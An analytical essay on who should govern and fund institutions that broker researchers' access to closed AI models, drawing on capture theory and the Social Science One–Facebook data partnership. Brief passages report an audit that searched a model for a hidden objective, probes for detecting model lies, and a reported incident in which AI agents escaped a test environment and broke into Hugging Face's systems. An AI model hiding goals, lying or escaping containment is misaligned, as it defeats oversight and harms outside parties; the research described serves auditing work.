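# Who Should Control and Pay for Brokers of Research Access to AI Models

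## What an access broker does and who has power over it

An access broker is an institution that obtains access to artificial intelligence models from the companies that build them and allocates it to outside researchers. Brokers are needed because most of the strongest models are closed. Their developers keep the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves, on their own servers. Everyone else uses the model through a chat product or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. A university group that needs deeper access, for instance to find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, has to ask the developer. The developer has a stake in the decision, because the research may embarrass it, expose its trade secrets or help a competitor.

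A broker would make some of those decisions instead of the developer. Who should govern and pay for it depends on which decisions it makes and who can influence each one.

### Why a public account is often not enough

Much useful research needs only the public product. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) points out that someone studying how a deployed chatbot treats its users should test that chatbot, because a company could give researchers a slightly different model through a special interface. The paper, written for the data-rights agency AWO with support from the Mozilla Foundation, draws on interviews with researchers in spring 2024 and a comparison of six developers. It found several problems with ordinary accounts. Most of the developers did not say clearly which version of a model, or which filters, a user was getting, so researchers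 could not be sure of repeating an experiment. Large automated tests are expensive. And to the company, a safety researcher trying to make a model misbehave looks the same as a person who wants it to misbehave. According to work by Longpre and colleagues that the paper cites, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research.

Some questions also can't be answered by prompting, however much of it an auditor does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an experiment in which separate teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, and the team with only an API did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho also tested the value of deeper access by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much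 of the target model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals. For catching a developer that passes off a false response as the model's real one, internal access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, the first internal layer that the probe could read mattered most.

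These are laboratory results, and the team built small classifiers specifically for the fairness and false-response tasks. A better method might get more out of deep access than these probes did. Still, the results suggest that the depth of access should follow the research question. Bucknall and Trager reached the same conclusion in their study of researchers' needs, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023). The results also give a broker something to bargain with, because extra queries or computing power can sometimes make up for a developer's refusal to open the model's internals.

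The kinds of access that researchers ask for are roughly these:

- Queries: sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word.
- Fine-tuning: training the model a little further on the researcher's own data, for instance to see how easily its safety training comes off.
- Internal activations: reading, or altering, the numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to an answer.
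- Logs: records of how people use the model and of what the developer's monitoring systems flagged.
- Unreleased models: versions still in training or awaiting launch, or versions without the usual safeguards.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, "black-box" level, an outsider sees only outputs and basic documentation. The middle level adds partial views of the internals and the ability to fine-tune. At the highest, "white-box" level, the outsider sees everything, including weights and training data.

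Deeper access generally brings more security risk, though the risk rises unevenly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. It rates plain queries among the least risky, though a patient user can still copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The paper was written for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The ratings are expert judgement, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert acknowledge, and are not yet backed by a record of actual breaches.

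### What a broker has to decide

Admission is partly a security matter. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators agree on staff screening and a check of the evaluator's own security before anyone gets access. Admission is also the stage most open to favouritism. OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of outside experts to test GPT-4 before release was skewed towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain, and Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants.

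The criteria for choosing projects also shape the research. A broker that ranks proposals by scientific merit will get different research from one that ranks them by urgency for safety, or from a developer that ranks them by usefulness to itself. The influence can be mild. In 2024 OpenAI and Cohere only listed the research areas that interested them, but applicants who read such a list will write their proposals to fit it.

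Deciding how deep the access should go takes the most technical skill, because the applicant has a reason to ask for everything and the developer has a reason to offer only an ordinary account. The two sides also lack shared terms for depth of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues drew up their access levels because the code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice.

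A developer can reasonably ask to review a paper before publication (prepublication review), since it may contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. But the same right lets the developer delete findings that are merely unflattering. A broker could limit this by setting the allowed grounds for deletion and a deadline for the review in advance, and by having someone other than the developer rule on disputes.

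Access also has to end, and Hurel and colleagues recommend login credentials that expire automatically because intruders can exploit old accounts that nobody closed. However, researchers worry that access will stop in the middle of a study, or that the developer will retire the model before anyone can check the result.

Finally, someone has to hear complaints. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers ran adequate appeals even for suspended accounts. They recommended independent reviewers, stated reasons and guaranteed response times. These are sensible rules for a broker too, since it will refuse applications and end projects early, and shouldn't be the only judge of its own refusals.

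### Neighbouring institutions

Several existing bodies do part of this work. An evaluator tests models itself, while a broker arranges for others to study them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is an evaluator. It is a borderline case because it has partnered with private testing organisations and Harrington and Vermeulen name it as a possible host for a brokered programme.

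A regulator can compel companies, but a broker ordinarily cannot. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator does a broker's job with legal power. It vets researchers' requests for data from the largest online platforms, and a platform may object only if it does not have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The law covers AI models only where they form part of a platform's service.

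Grant-makers give out money or resources and leave recipients to do the work on their own. The National Science Foundation's pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time and API credits, much of it donated by companies. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen counted $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft and $1.25 million in API credits from OpenAI. The programme chooses the researchers, as a broker would, but donors can attach conditions. Anthropic's credits, for example, were not for research on model safety.

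An archive owns or holds the material it lends, whereas a broker for closed models only passes on access that the developer can narrow, delay or withdraw. This condition is called supply dependence. Bau's 2023 proposal for a National Deep Inference Facility, where researchers would run experiments on models using public machines, is a borderline case. The facility would work as an archive for models it kept copies of, but could only be a broker for models that stayed with their developers.

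### Who can influence each decision

Developers, funders, governments and researchers all have some hold on a broker, and the hold differs from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Developers | Funders | Governments | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to admit | Refuse to serve a person or a country | Limit money to certain institutions | Require clearance; put their own testers first | Apply or stay away; sit on panels |
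| Which projects | Choose which models to offer, and for what | Earmark money for topics | Restrict sensitive topics | Propose and referee |
| How deep access goes | Withhold anything beyond an ordinary account | Pay for computing and secure facilities | Mandate access by law, or forbid it | Explain what a method needs |
| What may be published | Demand review and deletions | Insist on open publication | Classify results | Refuse to work on such terms |
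| When access ends | Revoke credentials; retire the model | Stop paying | Order a suspension | Finish early or protest |
| Who hears appeals | Ignore a ruling that no contract enforces | Pay for a panel, or not | Provide a court or regulator | Bring cases; serve as reviewers |

Developers have more power over a broker than funders do. A funder's refusal hurts a broker slowly, and another funder may step in, but a developer's refusal takes effect immediately, and no one else can supply that developer's model. Researchers seem to have the least power, but they can offer developers trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust among the company's reasons for inviting outside experts, and testers who could not credibly walk away would add little trust.

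Governments became much more active in 2026, especially in deciding who gets access to models. In June, Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the US government would approve preview access to a new model customer by customer. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order of the same month foresees a voluntary preview for the government before any other trusted partner, with a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* repeats a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that in September the White House asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when the ITPro article appeared. A broker with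 members in several countries would immediately have to deal with this kind of government involvement.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A broker's formal independence depends on its legal documents, such as a statute that a minister cannot quietly change, a charter that states its purpose, and rules that prevent developers from appointing its board members. These documents matter, but they determine only who may give the broker orders. A broker is independent in practice if it keeps its access to models and its funding after doing something unwelcome, such as admitting a hostile critic or backing a damaging paper.

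AISI is part of the state and does not depend on developers' money, but each developer still decides whether to give it access to a model before release. In 2023 five large companies promised it early access, yet by the spring of 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released new models without providing it. Access later improved, and between 2023 and 2025 the institute assessed 30 models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving prior access to AISI or any other organisation outside the United States, though AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same season.

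Private bodies can also face conditions on publication. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) states at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and OpenAI had a reason to check the text because METR had received confidential information. But readers cannot know what the post would have contained if it had not needed OpenAI's approval.

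The limits were tighter in the outside investigation of that summer's worst incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A charter would not have helped them much, since OpenAI controlled everything they needed to see. The "review board" that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 has the same weakness. It would recommend research proposals to developers, who would make the final decision, so even a board with irreproachable members could fail to get any researchers access.

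### Who allocates access at the end of 2026

Developers hold most of the power over research access to their models, as they did in 2024, when Harrington and Vermeulen described them as gatekeepers and recommended an independent body to select researchers and authorise their access. On 19 September 2026, Lavinda compared the public terms of ten open programmes that gave academics AI access or computing power (*After the Award*, 2026). Anthropic ran four of them and OpenAI ran two. The NAIRR Pilot was the only public one. Two universities and a Connecticut consortium ran the other three, partly by passing on credits for Anthropic's or Google's services, which made them small brokers, each with a single supplier.

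Nine of the ten programmes specified who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. Lavinda also followed one award, a workspace for 25 people at an American university. The university required a review of even free AI tools, and 18 days after the request the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case, and Lavinda was the researcher waiting for approval, but it points to the need for brokers to help researchers get approval from their own institutions, a job that proposals for brokers tend to leave out.

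Lavinda counted only programmes with public terms and no non-disclosure agreement, so the tally describes shallow access. This kind of access is growing fast. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* of 16 November announced free ChatGPT access for up to 200,000 researchers, with the next 50,000 grants going to eligible applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. When the programme launched in July, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to decide which scientific problems deserve attention. Awarding grants in order of application keeps the company from choosing projects, but it still chose what researchers receive, a subscription to its ordinary product.

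Companies grant deep access by invitation. In November OpenAI picked four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to work with internal material such as unfinished model versions, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These embedded evaluators study what the company has agreed to show them. OpenAI also gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but only for cybersecurity. Hurel and colleagues surveyed these arrangements in May, found no shared international framework and described decisions about access as ad hoc.

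Web, preprint and news searches in late 2026 found no general-purpose broker in operation, meaning one that obtains deep access from several developers and allocates it to researchers on its own judgement. The searches were not exhaustive and could have missed a small or very new one. The new organisations they did find do other work. AVERI, for example, founded by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, campaigns for independent safety audits, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The NAIRR Pilot is probably the closest to such a broker, since it takes contributions from competing companies and selects researchers itself, but it provides credits and computing time, with no right to look inside a closed model.

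## What capture means and how to recognise it

Capture is the lasting diversion of an institution from its public purpose to the interest of a party it depends on or ought to check. A single bad decision isn't capture, nor is a decision that happens to please a developer. Since there seems to be no general-purpose access broker yet, the theory comes from studies of regulators. Much of it applies to brokers, but brokers and regulators need different things from the companies they deal with.

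### How the idea developed

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in 1971, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". The state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, so its power is worth having. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. His examples included weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The usual explanation of why industry wins is that a few firms stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule while each consumer loses a little, so the firms organise and the consumers don't.

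Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. This is the weakest part of the theory because, as the economist Roger Noll objected, every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners will always find some. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled how an agency and the firm it regulates can collude against the politicians above them. The firm knows its own costs, the agency may find them out, and the politicians know least. If the firm profits from the politicians' ignorance, it will give the agency up to the full value of that profit to keep quiet. The politicians can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for honest reports, or they can reduce the firm's gain from secrecy.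 In the model they do the latter, by giving the firm a contract that rewards it less for cutting costs. This makes the firm less efficient but leaves less to collude over. The working-paper version also rejects the idea that regulation simply goes to the group willing to pay most.

A broker's board often cannot judge for itself whether a request for access is too dangerous to grant. The developer knows and the broker's technical staff may know, so the board has to take someone's word for it. A published rule on which kinds of study get which depth of access leaves the staff less room to favour the developer, though it will sometimes be wrong for an unusual study. A second technical opinion gives the board more information about the danger.

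Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars and journalists alleged capture far more often than they showed it. In their definition, capture consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do the following:

- Set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
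- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the interested party's.
- Show that the party intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive for capture is not enough to show that capture happened, because nearly every company has one. Carpenter and Moss's best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

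Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet. They thought the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline industry, came closest, but even there they found it hard to prove industry intent and action. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in New Rambler Review, called the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, but defend it because they think false alarms are currently the more common mistake.

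Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Stigler worried about firms that use regulation to keep rivals out, while Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for firms that get a regulator to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. Either could happen to a broker. Large developers might persuade it to adopt security requirements that smaller developers can't afford to meet, or it might quietly stop holding developers to their deadlines for reviewing papers.

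### Capture through information and culture

Capture does not require a bribe. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how companies can gain control by supplying too much information. American agencies have to consider what participants send them, and neither Congress nor the courts make the participants filter it. Companies therefore benefit from sending everything, and groups without the staff to read it all drop out. A developer could do this to a broker by answering a simple request with hundreds of pages of security documentation. It could more easily withhold the one fact the broker needs, and the broker may never discover that the fact exists.

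The legal scholar James Kwak called another route cultural capture. Officials who work closely with an industry come to share its assumptions and vocabulary, and then struggle to see problems any other way. Engstrom (2013) contrasts such "non-materialist" theories with the classic account, which is based on money and organisation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, trace cultural capture to a shared group identity, personal relationships and the status of those persuading the officials. A broker will be exposed to all of these, because the people best qualified to judge a request for model internals often used to work at a developer, or hope to.

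Carpenter and Moss apply their usual test here too, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and the firms deliberately brought it about. That test is sensible for accusing a company, but less useful for designing a broker, because the designer would want to keep the broker from drifting into the developers' way of thinking whether or not anyone planned it.

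### Three invented decisions

Suppose a broker's charter requires it to support the studies with the greatest scientific and public value that it can carry out safely, and outside referees score every proposal before the staff decide. The charter then provides the view of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for, and readers can see departures from it by comparing the staff's decisions with the scores.

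In a clear case of capture, the referees give their top score to a study of whether a developer's chatbot deceives its users. The developer's liaison officer writes to the broker's director that renewing the access agreement "would be difficult" if the study went ahead. The director rejects the study, and a note in the file gives the renewal as the reason. Over the next two rounds, after similar messages, the director rejects four more high-scoring studies of the same product and approves weaker proposals in their place. The first rejection alone would have been a bad decision under pressure. This is capture because the broker has repeatedly departed from its charter in the developer's favour, and the letters and the file note establish intent, action and cause.

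In the innocent case, a team asks for permission to alter a model's internals. The developer objects and sends evidence of a security hole in the broker's computing facility, which an independent engineer confirms. Until the hole is fixed, the broker lets the team read the internals but not change them, and it applies the same limit to every other developer's models. The developer acted deliberately and got what it wanted, and it may also have welcomed the delay to an awkward study. But the decision followed the charter, which requires safety, so this is consultation rather than capture. A broker needs plenty of consultation. Wei and colleagues call industry participation inevitable and often desirable, since companies have expertise that officials lack.

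Capture is harder to recognise when no developer has asked the broker for anything. Suppose that over two years the share of approved studies that could embarrass a developer falls from 30% to 12%. Two former employees of developers have joined the broker's staff, and the staff attend the developers' conferences. The director says that fewer good critical proposals have come in. That may be true, but researchers may also have stopped sending them because they expected a refusal.

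Here the requirements of shift and intent are both in doubt, and the evidence so far would not justify an accusation. If critical proposals with high scores fail more often than harmless ones with the same scores, the shift is real. If the broker is incompetent rather than captured, its lost files and late decisions should hurt flattering and critical studies about equally. Honest agreement between the broker and a developer is harder to tell from capture, because both produce decisions that the developer likes. The best evidence comes from cases where the broker's stated reasons go against the developer's interest. For example, a broker that refuses dangerous studies on principle should also refuse one that a developer badly wants.

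### What changes when the institution allocates access

In Stigler's theory, the industry wants to use the regulator's state power. Under supply dependence, the broker needs access that the developer controls, so the developer can damage the broker by letting an agreement lapse, without lobbying anyone. Social Science One, an academic partnership that relied on Facebook for data, was in this position. Donors and security agencies can also have this kind of power over a broker, so the captor need not be a company.

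Capture would also be harder to see in a broker than in a regulator. A regulator that goes easy on a company usually leaves a public record, such as a rule or a dropped case. When a captured broker turns down a study, outsiders will not hear of it unless the broker publishes its refusals.

And a broker can have a respectable reason to give in. Suppose that it supports 100 projects a year, all on one developer's models, and that approving a critical study adds five percentage points to the chance that the developer does not renew. If the chance was 10% before, it is now 15%, and the number of projects the broker can expect to support next year falls from 90 to 85:

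Expected loss = 0.05 × 100 = 5 projects

Only the increase in the chance matters, not the starting chance. If the critical study takes the place of an average project, it must be worth more than six average projects for the broker to gain from it. If a break with the developer would last three years, the loss is about 15 projects and the study must be worth more than 16. Few studies are worth that much, at least to a director who values projects this way.

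The risk also accumulates. If a broker approves ten such studies in a year, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of ending the arrangement, the arrangement has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten (0.95^10). Spreading the projects over several developers reduces the expected loss. With 25 projects on each of four developers' models, a study that annoys one developer loses the broker an average of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 projects, provided the other three don't react.

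The five points are invented, and a real broker would have to guess the figure. This uncertainty favours the developer, which can raise the broker's guess with a vague remark and never carry out a threat. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which industry threats deter a regulator that wants to serve the public, and a broker seems especially exposed to this.

A director who follows the arithmetic and refuses the study may sincerely believe that the refusal serves research. But if every director reasons this way, brokers will support only studies that developers don't mind, which defeats much of the purpose of having a broker. Whether this meets Carpenter and Moss's third requirement depends on whether the developer did anything to encourage the fear.

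A legal right to access changes this calculation. If the developer must renew access whatever the researchers find, the critical study doesn't raise the chance of losing it, and the expected loss is 0 × 100 = 0 projects. The study then only has to be worth more than the average project it displaces. But the right has to cover more than renewal. If the developer must renew but can delay, and a slowdown would prevent 20 projects, the same five-point increase in risk means an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 project. If the developer can cut off access for six months while a court hears the case, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 projects. So the law would need to set the depth of access and the deadlines, and a regulator or court would have to enforce them quickly. The broker would then depend on that regulator or court instead of the developer.

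### What studies of AI policy have found

Research on capture in AI has dealt with government policy, so it bears on brokers only indirectly. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in American civil society and four with think-tank staff in the EU and Britain. The researchers approached no one then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees discussed the purpose of AI regulation, then chose from a table the forms of industry influence they thought mattered most.

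Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss at all, came up in fifteen interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in thirteen, academic capture in ten, the selective release of information in nine, and the status of industry figures and media capture in seven each. Information overload, the mechanism Wagner described, came up in only one. No interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought had happened in finance. Most interviewees worried about weak regulation or none, and Stigler's concern, the use of rules against competitors, came up in only three interviews. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured.

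The findings on academia matter most for a broker. Interviewees said some researchers depend on companies because universities lack large computers, and one thought this dependence favoured work useful to whoever owns the computers. Some interviewees also doubted the independence of private auditors, who attend the same events as the companies they assess.

Interviews like these are good for finding out which channels exist and how they work, including private dinners that leave no public record, but they can't measure how much each channel changed policy. Fifteen of the 17 experts thought agenda-setting was important, but the sample wasn't random, and the interviewer had shown them a list of possible answers first. Excluding the developers' staff avoided one bias but also left out the people who know most about the developers' intent. The interviewees proposed 14 different goals for regulation,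 so they had no agreed definition of the public interest against which to measure a shift in policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted influence into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Each article had two annotators, who initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, but in 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say their results can't show effects on regulation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the instances they found are attempted influence.

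*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested information capture more directly, by extracting the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations on AI. (An "honest broker" in the paper is a commenter who widens the choices open to policymakers.) At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is evidence against a simple version of Wagner's theory in this field, though citation counts can't show which comments changed an official's mind. The data also leave out private meetings and withheld facts, which worried Wei's interviewees more. A similar study of brokers would miss a developer's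 remarks to a broker about renewal unless the broker had to record them.

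## A developer that can withhold access: Social Science One and Facebook's data

There are too few brokers of access to AI models to show how much harm their dependence on developers does when a developer withholds access, but social-media research has a well-documented case. In 2018 two professors set up Social Science One to obtain data from Facebook and pass it on to outside researchers. Scholars made the decisions, foundations paid for the research, and Facebook had no right to approve papers. The researchers still waited about twenty months for a dataset that the professors had expected to take two, which suggests that independent governance and funding were not enough to get data on time.

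### The design

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford began work on Social Science One a few days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. A Cambridge University researcher had passed data on at least 50 million Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In the *Conclusion* to a book on social-media research, Persily and Tucker call this an academic scandal as well as a corporate one, and think it discouraged companies from sharing data with anyone.

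King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe a standoff. Companies will not give the same researcher both full information and the freedom to publish without approval. Consultants who work inside a company get the information and sign away the freedom, while outside academics keep the freedom and see very little. King and Persily proposed giving the information to one group of scholars and the freedom to another:

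- A commission of senior scholars dealt with Facebook. Its core members signed non-disclosure agreements and could ask to see anything relevant. In return they gave up the right to publish from it without approval, and they could not apply for the grants.
- The commission chose questions that the data could answer and opened a competition to academics.
- The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit organisation, helped to run the peer review. Ethics specialists then read the proposals that had passed.
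- The commission made the final choice, because it knew which topics touched on secret litigation or trade secrets.
- The winners received data and a grant, and could publish without Facebook's approval.

Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled their money so that none of them could fund a study alone. Facebook paid the academics nothing and, according to Social Science One, covered its own costs of preparing and securing the data.

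Facebook did keep some powers. It chose the co-chairs together with the foundations, had to agree to the general topic, and could intervene if a project threatened its legal obligations, its litigation, its users' privacy, its trade secrets or its "competitive standing". "Competitive standing" could cover a great deal. Facebook also wrote the description of the topic, which limited the work to upcoming elections, and the main dataset it later released started in January 2017, two months after the US election that had caused the controversy. King and Persily replied that no company would take part without these rights, and that foundations and governments also choose the topics they fund. This is true, but the research that foundations and governments fund is not usually about their own products.

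The commission could enforce the agreement mainly through publicity. If Facebook withheld something it had agreed to provide, the commission had a duty to announce this without asking Facebook's permission. King and Persily do not describe any financial penalty.

### Twenty months instead of two

The call for proposals went out in July 2018. Axios' *Facebook gives researchers massive data set to study misinformation* (2018) relayed the group's premature claim that Facebook had already handed over roughly a petabyte of data. The data were still not ready in April 2019. By then, more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries had won grants, and Facebook had played no part in choosing them, according to Facebook's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (2019).

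Social Science One admitted in a progress report that Facebook had not provided what it had promised. The first version of the dataset listed web links that people had shared on Facebook, with the country where each link was most popular and whether fact-checkers had looked at it. To study who was exposed to misinformation, researchers also needed to know how many people had seen or clicked on each link and what kinds of people they were, but the dataset did not include this. In the same report, King and Persily wrote that they believed Facebook was still committed, since it had spent millions of dollars and hired about twenty people for the project. They may well have been right, but they had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the only company that could supply the data, so a reader could not put much weight on their reassurance.

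In August 2019 the funders wrote, in a letter quoted by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had been led to expect and that some could not complete their research. The funders recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the full dataset by 30 September. The SSRC promised to pay its current researchers in full whether or not Facebook delivered the data. Facebook released another dataset in September, but not the full one, and the Hewlett Foundation (2019) announced that the funders would not extend their support beyond the end of the year.

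Social Science One took a positive tone in a joint statement with Facebook, which emphasised that more than 60 researchers already had some data and could publish freely. On 11 December, its co-chairs and their European advisers published a much blunter protest through Social Science One, in which they complained of "eternal delays" and doubted whether the model could work. The design relied on public reports of this kind, but this one came 17 months after the call for proposals.

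Facebook released the full dataset two months later. According to King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, it covered 38 million links that users had publicly shared more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. The protest may have sped up the release, but it's hard to give it much credit, because the privacy method that made the release possible came out of more than a year of negotiation.

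The funders' sanctions mostly hurt the broker. The Omidyar Network had promised $1.35 million if the project met certain milestones. Drinkwater (2020), a director at Omidyar, explained in *Lessons learned and our continued pledge* that Omidyar never released the money because Social Science One had not met its obligations. Yet Drinkwater also thought the biggest single reason the project failed was that Facebook did not deliver on time. The condition protected Omidyar but gave it no leverage over Facebook, which had never been due to receive any of the foundations' money and so lost nothing when they withheld it.

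### Why the data came late

Hewlett commissioned an independent evaluation from the researchers Amy O'Hara and Jodi Nelson. They concluded that "investing in research was premature given the uncertainty of data access", according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Taking stock of an initial project to understand social media’s impact*. They also found that the partners had rushed, without taking the time to agree on shared values, governance, roles and grant practices. This led to confusion and conflict, which the delays made worse. Hewlett accepted this criticism and admitted that it had encouraged the other funders and the SSRC to join.

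Social Science One was not as well governed as its written design suggests, and it caused some of its own trouble. Better governance would not have produced the data, but it could have stopped the funders from awarding grants to 83 people before the data existed. Facebook's delay would then have done much less harm.

The funders disagreed about how badly the project had gone. Drinkwater wrote that it "did not succeed", and John Arnold, whose foundation was another funder, complained that "little could be learned" from the data, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook gives researchers too little data to complete project, donor says* reported. Hewlett thought the partnership had advanced the field, and counted 29 projects with more than 140 scholars in 21 countries. These numbers are weak evidence, because the SSRC paid its grants even to researchers whose data never arrived. Hewlett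 had stronger evidence in the SSRC's new framework for ethical review and the dataset that Facebook eventually released.

King and Persily's own defence was mainly legal. Facebook feared breaching the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a consent decree (a binding settlement) with the US Federal Trade Commission. It sometimes argued that these rules prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals even with their identities removed. King and Persily disagreed, but pointed out that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica. They spent most of the twenty months negotiating over privacy, trying to get different parts of Facebook to agree, and waiting for the company to build systems that could share data safely.

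The compromise was differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to data and censors some values so that nobody can work out what any individual did. The noise acts as measurement error and the censoring as selection bias, so an ordinary analysis will give wrong answers. King and colleagues developed statistical methods and software to correct for both, and compared the result to having a large sample instead of the whole dataset. Even so, some questions about small groups became impossible to answer.

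The evidence doesn't settle whether Facebook's privacy concerns were genuine. Persily and Tucker thought that platforms sometimes used privacy law as a pretext, though they also found the platforms' caution understandable while the law was so unclear. Facebook's spending on the project suggests that it was not simply stalling. But King and Persily thought that the European Data Protection Supervisor's January 2020 guidance supported a more permissive reading of the law, and the December protest pointed out that Facebook already approved businesses to use its APIs. The evidence falls well short of showing capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since nobody has shown that Facebook intended to divert the project.

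A broker in this position cannot tell whether a delay is honest or just convenient for the company. The European advisers sensibly proposed that platforms put in writing any legal barrier they claim prevents access. Lawyers outside the company could then check the claim.

King and Persily also wanted a legal safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it shared data under approved conditions. Persily and Tucker argued that this was not enough and that governments should also compel companies to share. They reasoned that a company's lawyers see only risk in sharing data while it remains optional. Persily resigned as co-chair in 2020 and planned to keep working towards government regulation. King continued with a small endowment and new, more specific agreements with Facebook, but warned in Social Science One's announcement that everyone would "have to see what happens in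 practice".

### Half of the American users were missing

On 10 September 2021 Facebook disclosed that its US data, which should have covered all US users, had accidentally left out the roughly half whose political leanings it could not detect. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported Facebook's own assessment that data on other countries did not appear to be affected.

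A few weeks earlier, Allen and colleagues had published a study of a different problem with the dataset, its restriction to links with at least 100 public shares. People are more likely to publicly share a fake news link than another link with the same number of views, so the restriction leaves fake news overrepresented. The study found that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the Facebook data for December 2018, against 2.5% in a representative sample from the research firm Nielsen. In an addendum, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the corrected data. The Facebook figure fell from 10% to 7%, so the dataset overstated fake news by about three times instead of four, and the main finding held.

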